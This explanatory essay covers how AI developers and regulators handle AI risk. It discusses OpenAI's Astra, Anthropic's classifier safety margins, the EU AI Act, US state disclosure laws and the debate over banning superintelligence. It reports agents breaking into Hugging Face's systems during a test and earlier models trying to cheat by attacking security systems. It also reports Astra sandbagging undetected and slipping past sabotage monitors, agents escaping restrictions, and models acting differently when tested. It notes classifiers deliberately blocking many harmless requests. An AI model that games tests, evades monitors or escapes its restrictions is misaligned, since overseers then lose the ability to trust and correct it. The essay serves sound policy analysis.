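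If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation before tightening security, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls. Acting early delayed parts of the model's development and release. This case supports precaution more strongly than either of the 2025 cases, but it is only one case, and a company has less reason to publicise a suspicion that proved unfounded.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September even though the danger had been confirmed, after judging that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would probably succeed within eight attempts. But real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also watches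 for accounts that keep trying, so it does not rely on refusals alone to stop every attack.

OpenAI also had to consider what the model might do without a malicious user. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI based a new test on the incident. The test set hard or impossible tasks and gave the model a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never tried.

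That is a large improvement, but as in the driverless car example, a count of zero doesn't rule out rare events. Test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave differently when it believes the situation is real.

OpenAI's second line of defence is a monitoring system that checks the model's written reasoning and actions, and stops anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past them during sabotage tasks. The monitors are therefore less likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra than by its predecessor, although Astra also appears less likely to misbehave.

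### A wider margin at Anthropic

Also on 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can access it directly.

Anthropic judged that the model could help with known weapons but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The company held this view "with some uncertainty" and kept the previous version's biological safeguards.

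In cybersecurity, it chose what it called a wider safety margin, meaning that the classifiers block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous. With a narrow margin, the classifiers block 90 of them along with 2,000 harmless requests, while with a wide margin they block 98 dangerous requests and 10,000 harmless ones. The wider margin therefore stops 8 more dangerous requests but blocks 8,000 more harmless ones, so it is worth having if letting through one dangerous request is at least 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

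A company can count complaints from the users it blocks, but it can only guess at the harm from an attack that has not happened. Many of the blocked users may be defenders trying to fix their own software. Anthropic decided to let all users have Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, and said it would keep the wide safety margin while it works on better classifiers.

The company also raised its estimate, from "very low" to "low", of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe through unintended behaviour. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. An uncertainty-based approach would recommend this change, since the incidents had shown that the company understood its models less well than it thought.

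### Staged release

Developers can also limit who gets a model first. The Frontier Model Forum lists staged release as an access control, along with checking users' identities and giving different users different levels of access.

Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that in October 2026 Google initially gave its new model only to selected cybersecurity defenders. It planned a wider release after gathering feedback and adjusting the safeguards. OpenAI released Astra to the public within days of confirming its abilities, but limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, was to get those functions next.

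A staged release gives defenders a head start on repairing flaws and also reveals ordinary faults, such as a classifier that keeps blocking legitimate work. It reveals much less about misuse, because the company has chosen the first users for being trustworthy. A small group also cannot show how often something rare will happen. If 1 user in 100,000 would cause serious harm, a trial with 1,000 typical users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a trial with vetted users has an even smaller chance.

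A staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the model. Google can delay or withdraw access to Carbon because it runs on Google's computers. The developer of an open-weight model can let a few people test it first, but cannot withdraw it after publishing the weights.

### "Risk management done wrong"

Anthropic published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Soon afterwards, simeon_c argued in an AI Alignment Forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, that such policies lacked core parts of ordinary risk management. A company that relies on a capability threshold can skip two steps from the ransomware example, setting a limit on the extra losses and estimating them, so outsiders can't tell how much risk remains.

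Thresholds are easier to test, however. OpenAI could find out in a month whether Astra could break into a browser, but not how many attacks criminals would carry out with it. A company that had to publish a good estimate of that number before acting might never act. The criticism is strongest after the company has added its safeguards, because a threshold doesn't help it decide whether they are enough.

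Anthropic has since moved closer to what the critics wanted. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a third version, which requires regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of its safety work (Anthropic, 2026). Since April, it has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of the reports. The trust must approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a chain of claims about how likely the company's models are to cause a catastrophe. One claim, based partly on experience with earlier models and recent test results, is that the models are very unlikely to have severe and widespread behavioural faults that nobody has detected. The report then lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as hidden abilities or sudden changes as models grow. An outsider can dispute each of these points, but an expression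 like "very unlikely" can mean anything from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10,000.

Another complaint about the new version is that it weakens Anthropic's promises. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* made a similar complaint in 2025, pointing out that the company had promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Anthropic then released Opus 4 under the third level without publishing a definition of the fourth.

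GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* takes a more favourable view. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, and that the reports and roadmap make Anthropic more transparent. But it notes that these documents still rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

GovAI is probably right that an unrealistic promise is worth little. But a firm rule is useful in a way that a detailed report is not, because outsiders can tell when the company has broken it. This matters most when the evidence is unclear. In all of these cases, the company that wanted to release the model also decided how much doubt about its safety was acceptable.

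## Which approach do AI laws and regulators take?

Laws can make some of these decisions for the company. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to anyone who supplies AI in the EU, including companies from other countries. Van den Berg lists the Act as an example of risk-based regulation. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as Guide 51 does. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026.

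Despite this definition, many of the Act's duties do not depend on a probability estimate. Legislators sorted AI into categories in advance, and a company can learn most of its duties by finding which category its AI falls into. *AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) describes the four categories in the first draft: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems such as chatbots that need extra transparency, and everything else. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models.

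### Practices banned outright

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI regardless of what a risk assessment might show. Nobody may use AI to build a face recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, or to predict from someone's personality alone that they will commit a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

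*Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the banned practices as ones that "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values". This reasoning is hazard-based, as it is for EU restrictions on chemicals that cause cancer. An employer can't escape the ban on using software to read emotions by showing that the software rarely makes mistakes.

But most of the bans prohibit a particular use and leave the technology available. For example, a shop may still be able to use emotion-reading software on its customers, subject to other rules. The ban therefore reduces exposure for the public as a whole but doesn't remove the hazard.

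Some of the detailed rules also depend on estimates of risk. The ban on manipulative AI covers only systems that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Police may use live face recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person. They must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if they did not use it, and how using it would affect people's rights. A judge or independent authority must approve the use, but in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

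The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that makes realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended to make such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatably make it and lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, explains that companies may still develop the underlying ability to generate images. A company can comply by cleaning its training data, training the model to refuse or filtering the results, and the law does not rank these methods.

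A hazard-based rule would have put data cleaning first. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because users can often undo the models' trained refusals. The law expects safeguards to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". Whether trained refusals meet that standard therefore depends largely on whether a few hundred steps of retraining count as significant.

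There is little evidence yet of how well the bans work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that a year after the first bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. Companies may have obeyed, or nobody may have checked. A 2026 review by the European Commission, the EU's executive, said that the bans' enforcement rules would apply only from August 2026 and that countries were still choosing their regulators.

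### High-risk systems

The Act's high-risk systems include AI for listed uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Since the 2026 changes, AI whose failure would endanger health or safety counts as a safety component, even if its maker sells it only as a convenience. This test depends on what a failure would do, however unlikely the failure is.

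Once a system is in the high-risk category, its provider has to manage its risks one by one. *Article 9*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them and adopt measures against them, in this order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risks through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Add controls for the risks that the provider cannot eliminate.
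3. Give users information and, where appropriate, training.

This is close to Guide 51's order and to the hierarchy of controls. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and finds that the software favours some ethnic groups because it uses postcodes. The company could remove the postcodes, correct the scores afterwards or warn employers about the bias. Under Article 9, the company should first ask whether it can remove the postcodes, and it can't rely on the warning if a better design is feasible.

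Article 9 puts eliminating and reducing risks in the same step, so it doesn't firmly rank removing a hazard above reducing it. The first draft required risks to be eliminated or reduced "as far as possible", which legislators changed to "as far as technically feasible". The provider must also judge that both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk are acceptable, but Article 9 gives no figure for an acceptable risk.

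Another clause limits Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. If employers' reliance on hiring software makes it harder for unusual applicants to find work anywhere, and no change to one product would help, the provider's assessment may not cover that harm.

Article 9 deals with uncertainty mainly through monitoring. The provider must look for further risks in data from the system's use and review its assessment throughout the system's life. It must also choose its test measures and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, so that it can't decide what score is good enough after seeing the results.

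### A threshold for computing power

General-purpose models have no single use that legislators could list, so the EU AI Act sorts them by capability. *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> (ten trillion trillion) operations. Running together, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

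A model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely through society. Its provider has to test it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, even if no one has yet estimated a harm.

The threshold works somewhat like the EU's rules for chemical sites, which impose extra duties on sites that store more than a set number of tonnes of a dangerous substance. But a tonne of chlorine is itself hazardous, whereas computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. Regulators can't wait until then, so they use something they can measure during training. This makes the threshold an uncertainty-based rule, although its purpose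 is to detect a hazard.

The threshold can include a harmless model that used a lot of computing power inefficiently. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In *Uncertainty* (2022), Yarnold, Maher and colleagues describe two versions of the precautionary principle. The weak version requires those who want precautions to justify them, while the strong version requires those who introduce a technology to show that it is safe. Article 51 resembles the strong version, except that a provider who fails to convince the Commission faces extra duties rather than a ban.

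A dangerous model can also fall below the threshold. The biological model ESM3 used about a tenth of the computing that would trigger the presumption. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its users, autonomy and access to tools, but this takes a separate decision.

The problem gets worse as models need less computing to reach a given ability. Suppose the computing needed halves every year. If a model needs 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today, an equally capable one will need only 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, which is half the threshold. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) observed that the threshold covered all the leading models of the time but might change. The Commission can change it, but it was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the text of July 2026.

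A deeper difficulty is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model that can help a novice make a virus does not become safer when a better model appears. One reason the European Commission gives for a moving standard is that society may adapt to more advanced models. This is plausible for hacking, because defenders can use the same models to repair their software, but less plausible for viruses, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating a program.

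### Safety margins in the Code of Practice

The Act does not explain in detail how to manage systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does, in a safety and security chapter drafted by independent experts including Yoshua Bengio. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the experts call the chapter one way to comply with the Act's duties for the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it have to show that they comply some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

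Companies that sign agree to identify systemic risks, analyse them and define tiers for each, usually in terms of what the model can do. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and proceed with the model only if it is. Most of this is risk-by-risk management with capability thresholds. But the companies also have to include a safety margin, which must account for three sources of uncertainty:

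- **The danger itself.** The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example when users give it better tools.
- **The assessment.** Testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been wrong before.
- **The safeguards.** People may get around them or switch them off.

The second point suggests how to choose the size of a margin. Suppose later testing showed that a company's last five assessments had understated its models' abilities by 2, 4, 5, 6 and 13 points. A margin of 6 points would have been enough in four of the five cases, and a margin of 13 in all five. Five cases are not many, and the next model may differ from all of them, but basing the margin on past errors is better than picking a number that sounds cautious.

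The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, and neither do two templates for developers' policies from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) bases margins on "uncertainty levels", and METR's *Safety and Security Framework* includes a margin among the grounds for deciding that a risk is unacceptable. But a company that signs the Code has to explain its choice of margin to the Commission. This is an improvement on the policies companies wrote for themselves, because an official can ask why the company chose that margin rather than a larger one.

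The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that scientists do not yet have enough data to assess fully. A company may therefore have to withhold a model whose dangers it cannot measure well, so the Code mixes all three approaches.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU has introduced the Act in stages and postponed some of them. The table shows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* alongside the approach each part of the Act most resembles.

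| Part of the Act | Closest approach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | Hazard-based | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Hazard-based, with an exception for adequate safeguards | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | Uncertainty-based trigger, then risk-by-risk management | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
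| Risk management for listed high-risk uses | Risk-by-risk | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Risk management for AI in regulated products | Risk-by-risk | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The part of the Act that most resembles ordinary risk management therefore does not yet apply. According to the postponing regulation, it was delayed because technical standards and appointments of national authorities were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. Without an agreed way to measure risk, a regulator can still enforce a ban on scraping faces, but will find it much harder to decide whether a hiring system's remaining risk is acceptable.

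The postponement will also have effects after 2027, because a company that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. The rule spares companies from recalling old products, but it could discourage them from redesigning a system to remove a hazard, since the redesigned version would have to meet all the requirements.

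The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's model Astra could already break into well-protected systems at this stage. The Code partly covers this stage, because the companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce systemic risks during development.

### Disclosure laws in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest developers of advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15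 days.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

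These duties mainly reduce uncertainty. A published framework lets outsiders see what the company plans to do and notice if it does something else. It reduces risk only if the company behaves better as a result, perhaps because it fears embarrassment or a fine. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

Incident reports can reveal a pattern that no single company would notice. Suppose a fault causes an incident at each company once every five years on average. One company has an 18% chance of seeing an incident in any year, but a regulator who receives reports from ten companies has an 86% chance of seeing at least one. The reports reduce risk if the regulator warns the other companies and they fix the fault. New York's shorter reporting deadline helps most with dangers that spread quickly.

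Under California's law, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most near misses therefore go unreported, although they are more common than disasters and people could learn from them with much less harm. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in one respect, since it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

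Audits in Illinois will reduce a different uncertainty, about whether a company is telling the truth. An auditor may discover that staff skipped a test the company had promised to run. But a company that promised only weak tests could pass the audit with a dangerous model.

None of these duties requires a developer to remove a dangerous ability. California's law also doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Companies that sign the EU's Code agree to set one and to hold back a model that exceeds it.

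### Uncertainty in Norway's definition of risk

A regulator can also include uncertainty in its definition of risk. Norway's Ocean Safety Authority (Havtil) supervises safety in the country's offshore oil and gas industry. Its guidelines define risk as the consequences of an activity "with associated uncertainty". This definition resembles Aven's and does not mention probability.

The definition has practical effects. Under one section of Havtil's Framework Regulations, which combines all three approaches, companies that know too little about the effects of a technical solution must choose options that reduce the uncertainty. They must also replace things that could cause harm with less harmful ones, and reduce risk further unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

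In a hypothetical case, an oil company has an alarm that misses 2 in every 1,000 dangerous rises in well pressure, according to twenty years of records. A supplier offers an AI system that it says misses only 1 in 1,000, based on tests at three wells. A manager who judges risk by multiplying probability by severity would compare only the two miss rates and replace the alarm. A manager who follows the Norwegian rules has to consider how little is known about the AI system, and might run both systems together for a few years, preferably with separate pressure sensors.

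Three members of Havtil's staff, Lootz, Bergh and Heide, discussed AI in the petroleum industry at a safety conference in June 2025. Their paper, *Risk Management and Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence in a High Hazard Industry* (2025), states that people know little about AI's possible consequences and that AI involves more uncertainties than other technologies. They pointed to the speed of development, unreliable predictions, and unexpected or malicious use. They also worried that oil companies were bringing in AI specialists who did not know how serious offshore accidents can be. They expected the concept of uncertainty in Havtil's regulations to become more important as companies adopt AI.

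This is the judgement of experienced regulators, who did not test whether the Norwegian definition leads to fewer accidents. The definition also makes some disputes harder to settle. An inspector can check whether a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but the inspector and the company may honestly disagree about whether three wells are enough.

### Does risk regulation assume too much?

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, criticised risk regulation in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). Her first objection is that it usually tries to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom considers whether they should. Article 9 fits this description, since a provider of hiring software can follow every step without asking whether a computer should rank job applicants. Article 5 partly answers the objection, because it bans some uses that legislators decided should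 not happen. But they made that decision before the risk management began, and the list of bans is short.

Kaminski also argues that risk regulation works best for harms that people can count. Analysts can count missed tumours, but they have no good unit for the humiliation of a worker whose employer's software constantly watches their face. If a law requires a measurement, a harm like this may get a low score or none. Choosing an acceptable error rate can then look like a technical matter, though it is a decision about whose interests matter. Risk regulation also does little to compensate people after they are harmed.

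Budish reached a similar conclusion from a review of about 35 sets of AI principles. Nearly a third gave risk a central role, but none adequately explained how to measure it under uncertainty. Budish blames this partly on programmers' need for exact rules, and recommends that governments rely more on discussion with the people affected. Budish accepts that this would make regulation less predictable. That would be a serious drawback for a company that needs to know before launch whether its product is legal. The economist Bronwyn Howell objects more broadly that rules made for measurable risks do not suit AI.

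The main defence of risk-based law is that regulators can't examine everything. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* sets out a framework for keeping advance controls in proportion to the risk. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI systems, 500 of which cause 90% of the harm, and its regulator can inspect 500 a year. Random inspections would cover about 5% of the harm, while inspecting those 500 would cover 90%. Even if the regulator identified only half of them, its inspections would cover at least 45%.

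This is a strong argument for setting priorities, but Kaminski's point about measurement still applies. If regulators overlook humiliation when they draw up the list, they will send their inspectors to the wrong places. Yarnold and colleagues observe that scientists can analyse a risk, but that deciding whether to tolerate it is a subjective judgement. Proportionate duties are easier to defend when legislators make that judgement openly, as they did with the bans, than when each company makes it in its own risk assessment.

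Defenders can also point out that governments can revise these laws. In 2026 the EU added a ban after sexual deepfakes had become widespread, and the Commission must keep reviewing the lists of bans and high-risk uses. Revision works fairly well for hiring software, because rejected applicants can complain and a regulator can order the company to change it, but badly for a dangerous open-weight model, because nobody can recall it once it has been released.

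## Should advanced AI be stopped at its source, managed risk by risk, or met with resilience?

Some people want governments to prohibit the most advanced AI before anyone builds it, because fines and revised laws cannot undo a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to enforce them. Others would let developers continue as long as they keep the risks below an agreed limit, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. A third group doubts that anyone can identify the risks in advance, and would rather prepare society to withstand harm from any source.

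### Prohibiting superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. When the statement appeared in October 2025, its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

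The prohibition is hazard-based, because it would apply however likely a catastrophe was, but the conditions for lifting it depend partly on what scientists know. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes a signatory who denied that the prohibition was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures. But experts who disagree about AI may never reach a consensus, and the prohibition would then have the same effect as a ban.

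### Only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that nobody could rely on safeguards added later. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into two periods. Before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, researchers can test their safety methods and recover from mistakes. Afterwards, the methods have to work on AI more powerful than any researchers have tested them on.

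The supplement compares this to choosing a dictator. Suppose people want to know whether Bob would abuse absolute power over their country, so they first put him in charge of a town. He may behave well there only because the townspeople can still stop him. Researchers could trick an AI system into believing it could take over and see what it does, but a system that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about.

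*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues against expecting to correct mistakes later, since people might be unable to correct a powerful AI system if the fault made it resist correction. It draws a comparison with NASA's Viking 1 lander, which could receive software updates by radio after it reached Mars. In 1982, engineers sent an update to fix a battery problem and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

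The comparison with space probes is helpful but selective. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before it failed, and the supplement accepts that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt when they understand a system well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI researchers clearly lack that understanding.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers the book's main thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to give AI the goals people intend, whether an AI system with other goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The argument about testing does not settle these questions, because it shows only that tests on weaker AI cannot prove stronger AI safe, not that stronger AI is likely to be dangerous. MIRI's researchers do believe that it is. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast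 and colleagues call human extinction the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

### Enforcing a prohibition

MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025, initially for the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it would prohibit any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is ten times higher, and about 30 models had passed that threshold by 2025. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A technical body set up by the treaty could also authorise some specialised training runs, such as those for medical purposes.

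Owners would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the prohibited amount, so someone who stayed just below the chip limit could not secretly train a very large model in a few months. This protection would weaken if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and chips. As a last resort, the treaty would allow countries to use cyberattacks or military force against sites where someone was developing superintelligence.

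Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to this kind of policy in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously expensive, but they are at least partly enforceable because the weapons require enriched uranium. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments would have to keep tightening the rules, perhaps by licensing every new model and restricting the movement of researchers.

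MIRI answers that advanced chips are a physical bottleneck too. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the advanced lithography machines it uses come only from the Dutch company ASML. This is a good answer while the most capable models need tens of thousands of chips, but it weakens as training requires fewer. MIRI's plan would then depend more on its restrictions on research.

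Politics is the more immediate obstacle. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that the treaty would be technically sufficient today, but accept that the political will does not yet exist. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true of a government that takes the danger seriously, but one that thinks it unlikely may see a large military advantage in building the AI first.

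### Keeping risk below a limit

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to borrow methods from industries that already manage deadly technologies. The American aviation regulator, for example, sets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set limits for AI too, through a democratic process, and that companies should set and document their own until then.

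A company then has to translate the limit into things it can measure. In the paper's fictional example, the limit is a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. Experts conclude that once a model scores 60% on a certain hacking test, the company can stay within this limit only by meeting a particular security standard. The company therefore has to meet that standard when the model reaches 60%.

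The limit, the model's abilities and the required safeguards depend on one another. Suppose a model without safeguards would have a 5% chance per year of causing damage on this scale (these figures are also invented). To stay within the 1% limit, the safeguards must prevent at least 80% of the risk. If a more capable model raises the chance to 20%, they must prevent at least 95%. If the best available safeguards prevent only 90%, a 2% risk remains, and the company must pause development until it can meet the limit.

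Campos and colleagues also suggest treating the limit as a single budget for all the risks together. A company that uses most of its budget on risks from a model's coding ability can accept less risk from the model's ability in biology.

The main objection to setting a risk limit for AI is that regulators would have no record to compare it with, whereas aviation regulators have decades of flights and crashes. Campos and colleagues admit that current methods cannot rigorously show that safeguards keep a risk below the limit. They reply that companies already accept some level of risk without stating it, and that a stated limit would at least give people something to dispute.

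This does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who distrust any test on a system too weak to take over. But Campos and colleagues partly agree with them. They argue that once a model has sufficiently dangerous abilities, its developer needs positive evidence that it won't cause harm, and that as of early 2025 no method could provide strong evidence of this for large language models. Without such a method, developers who followed the framework strictly would have to stop once a model had those abilities. The remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is partly about when to stop and whether people would recognise when they had reached that point.

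Companies have adopted parts of this approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve that have published a policy for managing these risks, though AI companies still mostly rely on capability thresholds instead of a limit on harm.

### Preparing for harm that nobody predicted

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. Generative AI, which produces text and other content, keeps changing, and so do the societies that use it, so Howell considers some harm inevitable. The paper favors rules for specific uses over rules for AI in general, and it also supports insurance and other ways to compensate victims.

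Rules for specific uses work best when someone is responsible for the use. A hospital can require a doctor to check an AI system's diagnosis, but a criminal with an open-weight model will ignore the rules. Insurance is also limited, because it can compensate a patient for a mistake but can't compensate a society that has collapsed. Insurers also need some idea of how likely a harm is before they can set a price, so Howell's proposal still requires some estimates.

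Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and reject attempts to base policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters of such a catastrophe have no records of similar events, as car insurers have of past crashes, and no precise model to work from, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more.

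Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish dangers that may turn out not to exist. In early 2025, astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. They think the danger of an AI system pursuing the wrong goals until it destroys humanity may be similar, because research could show that the risk is zero. But researchers can't settle the question for AI by direct measurement, as astronomers did, and governments may have to decide before researchers have an answer.

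They therefore recommend policies that would help whether or not their view of AI is right. These include early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to use AI. Governments can guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

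Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from cybersecurity. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale that people cannot match. Anyone can download many of these tools, but defenders have benefited greatly because they have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes can be painful. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

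Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations conflict directly with a prohibition. They recommend making powerful models widely available to prevent a few companies from controlling them, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also mostly oppose removing dangerous abilities from models, because they think relying on such restrictions leaves society unprepared when somebody obtains the abilities anyway.

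An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (2026) objects that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would notice a dangerous system long before it had enough power to cause extinction. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some as quickly as possible, the owner would shut it down, and nobody would let it make important decisions.

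Events in 2026 support both sides. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, they caused no catastrophe, and OpenAI used the incident to test a later model. But early misbehaviour protects people only if somebody notices it and acts on it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents had begun escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May, and that the company gave only a partial account at the end of July.

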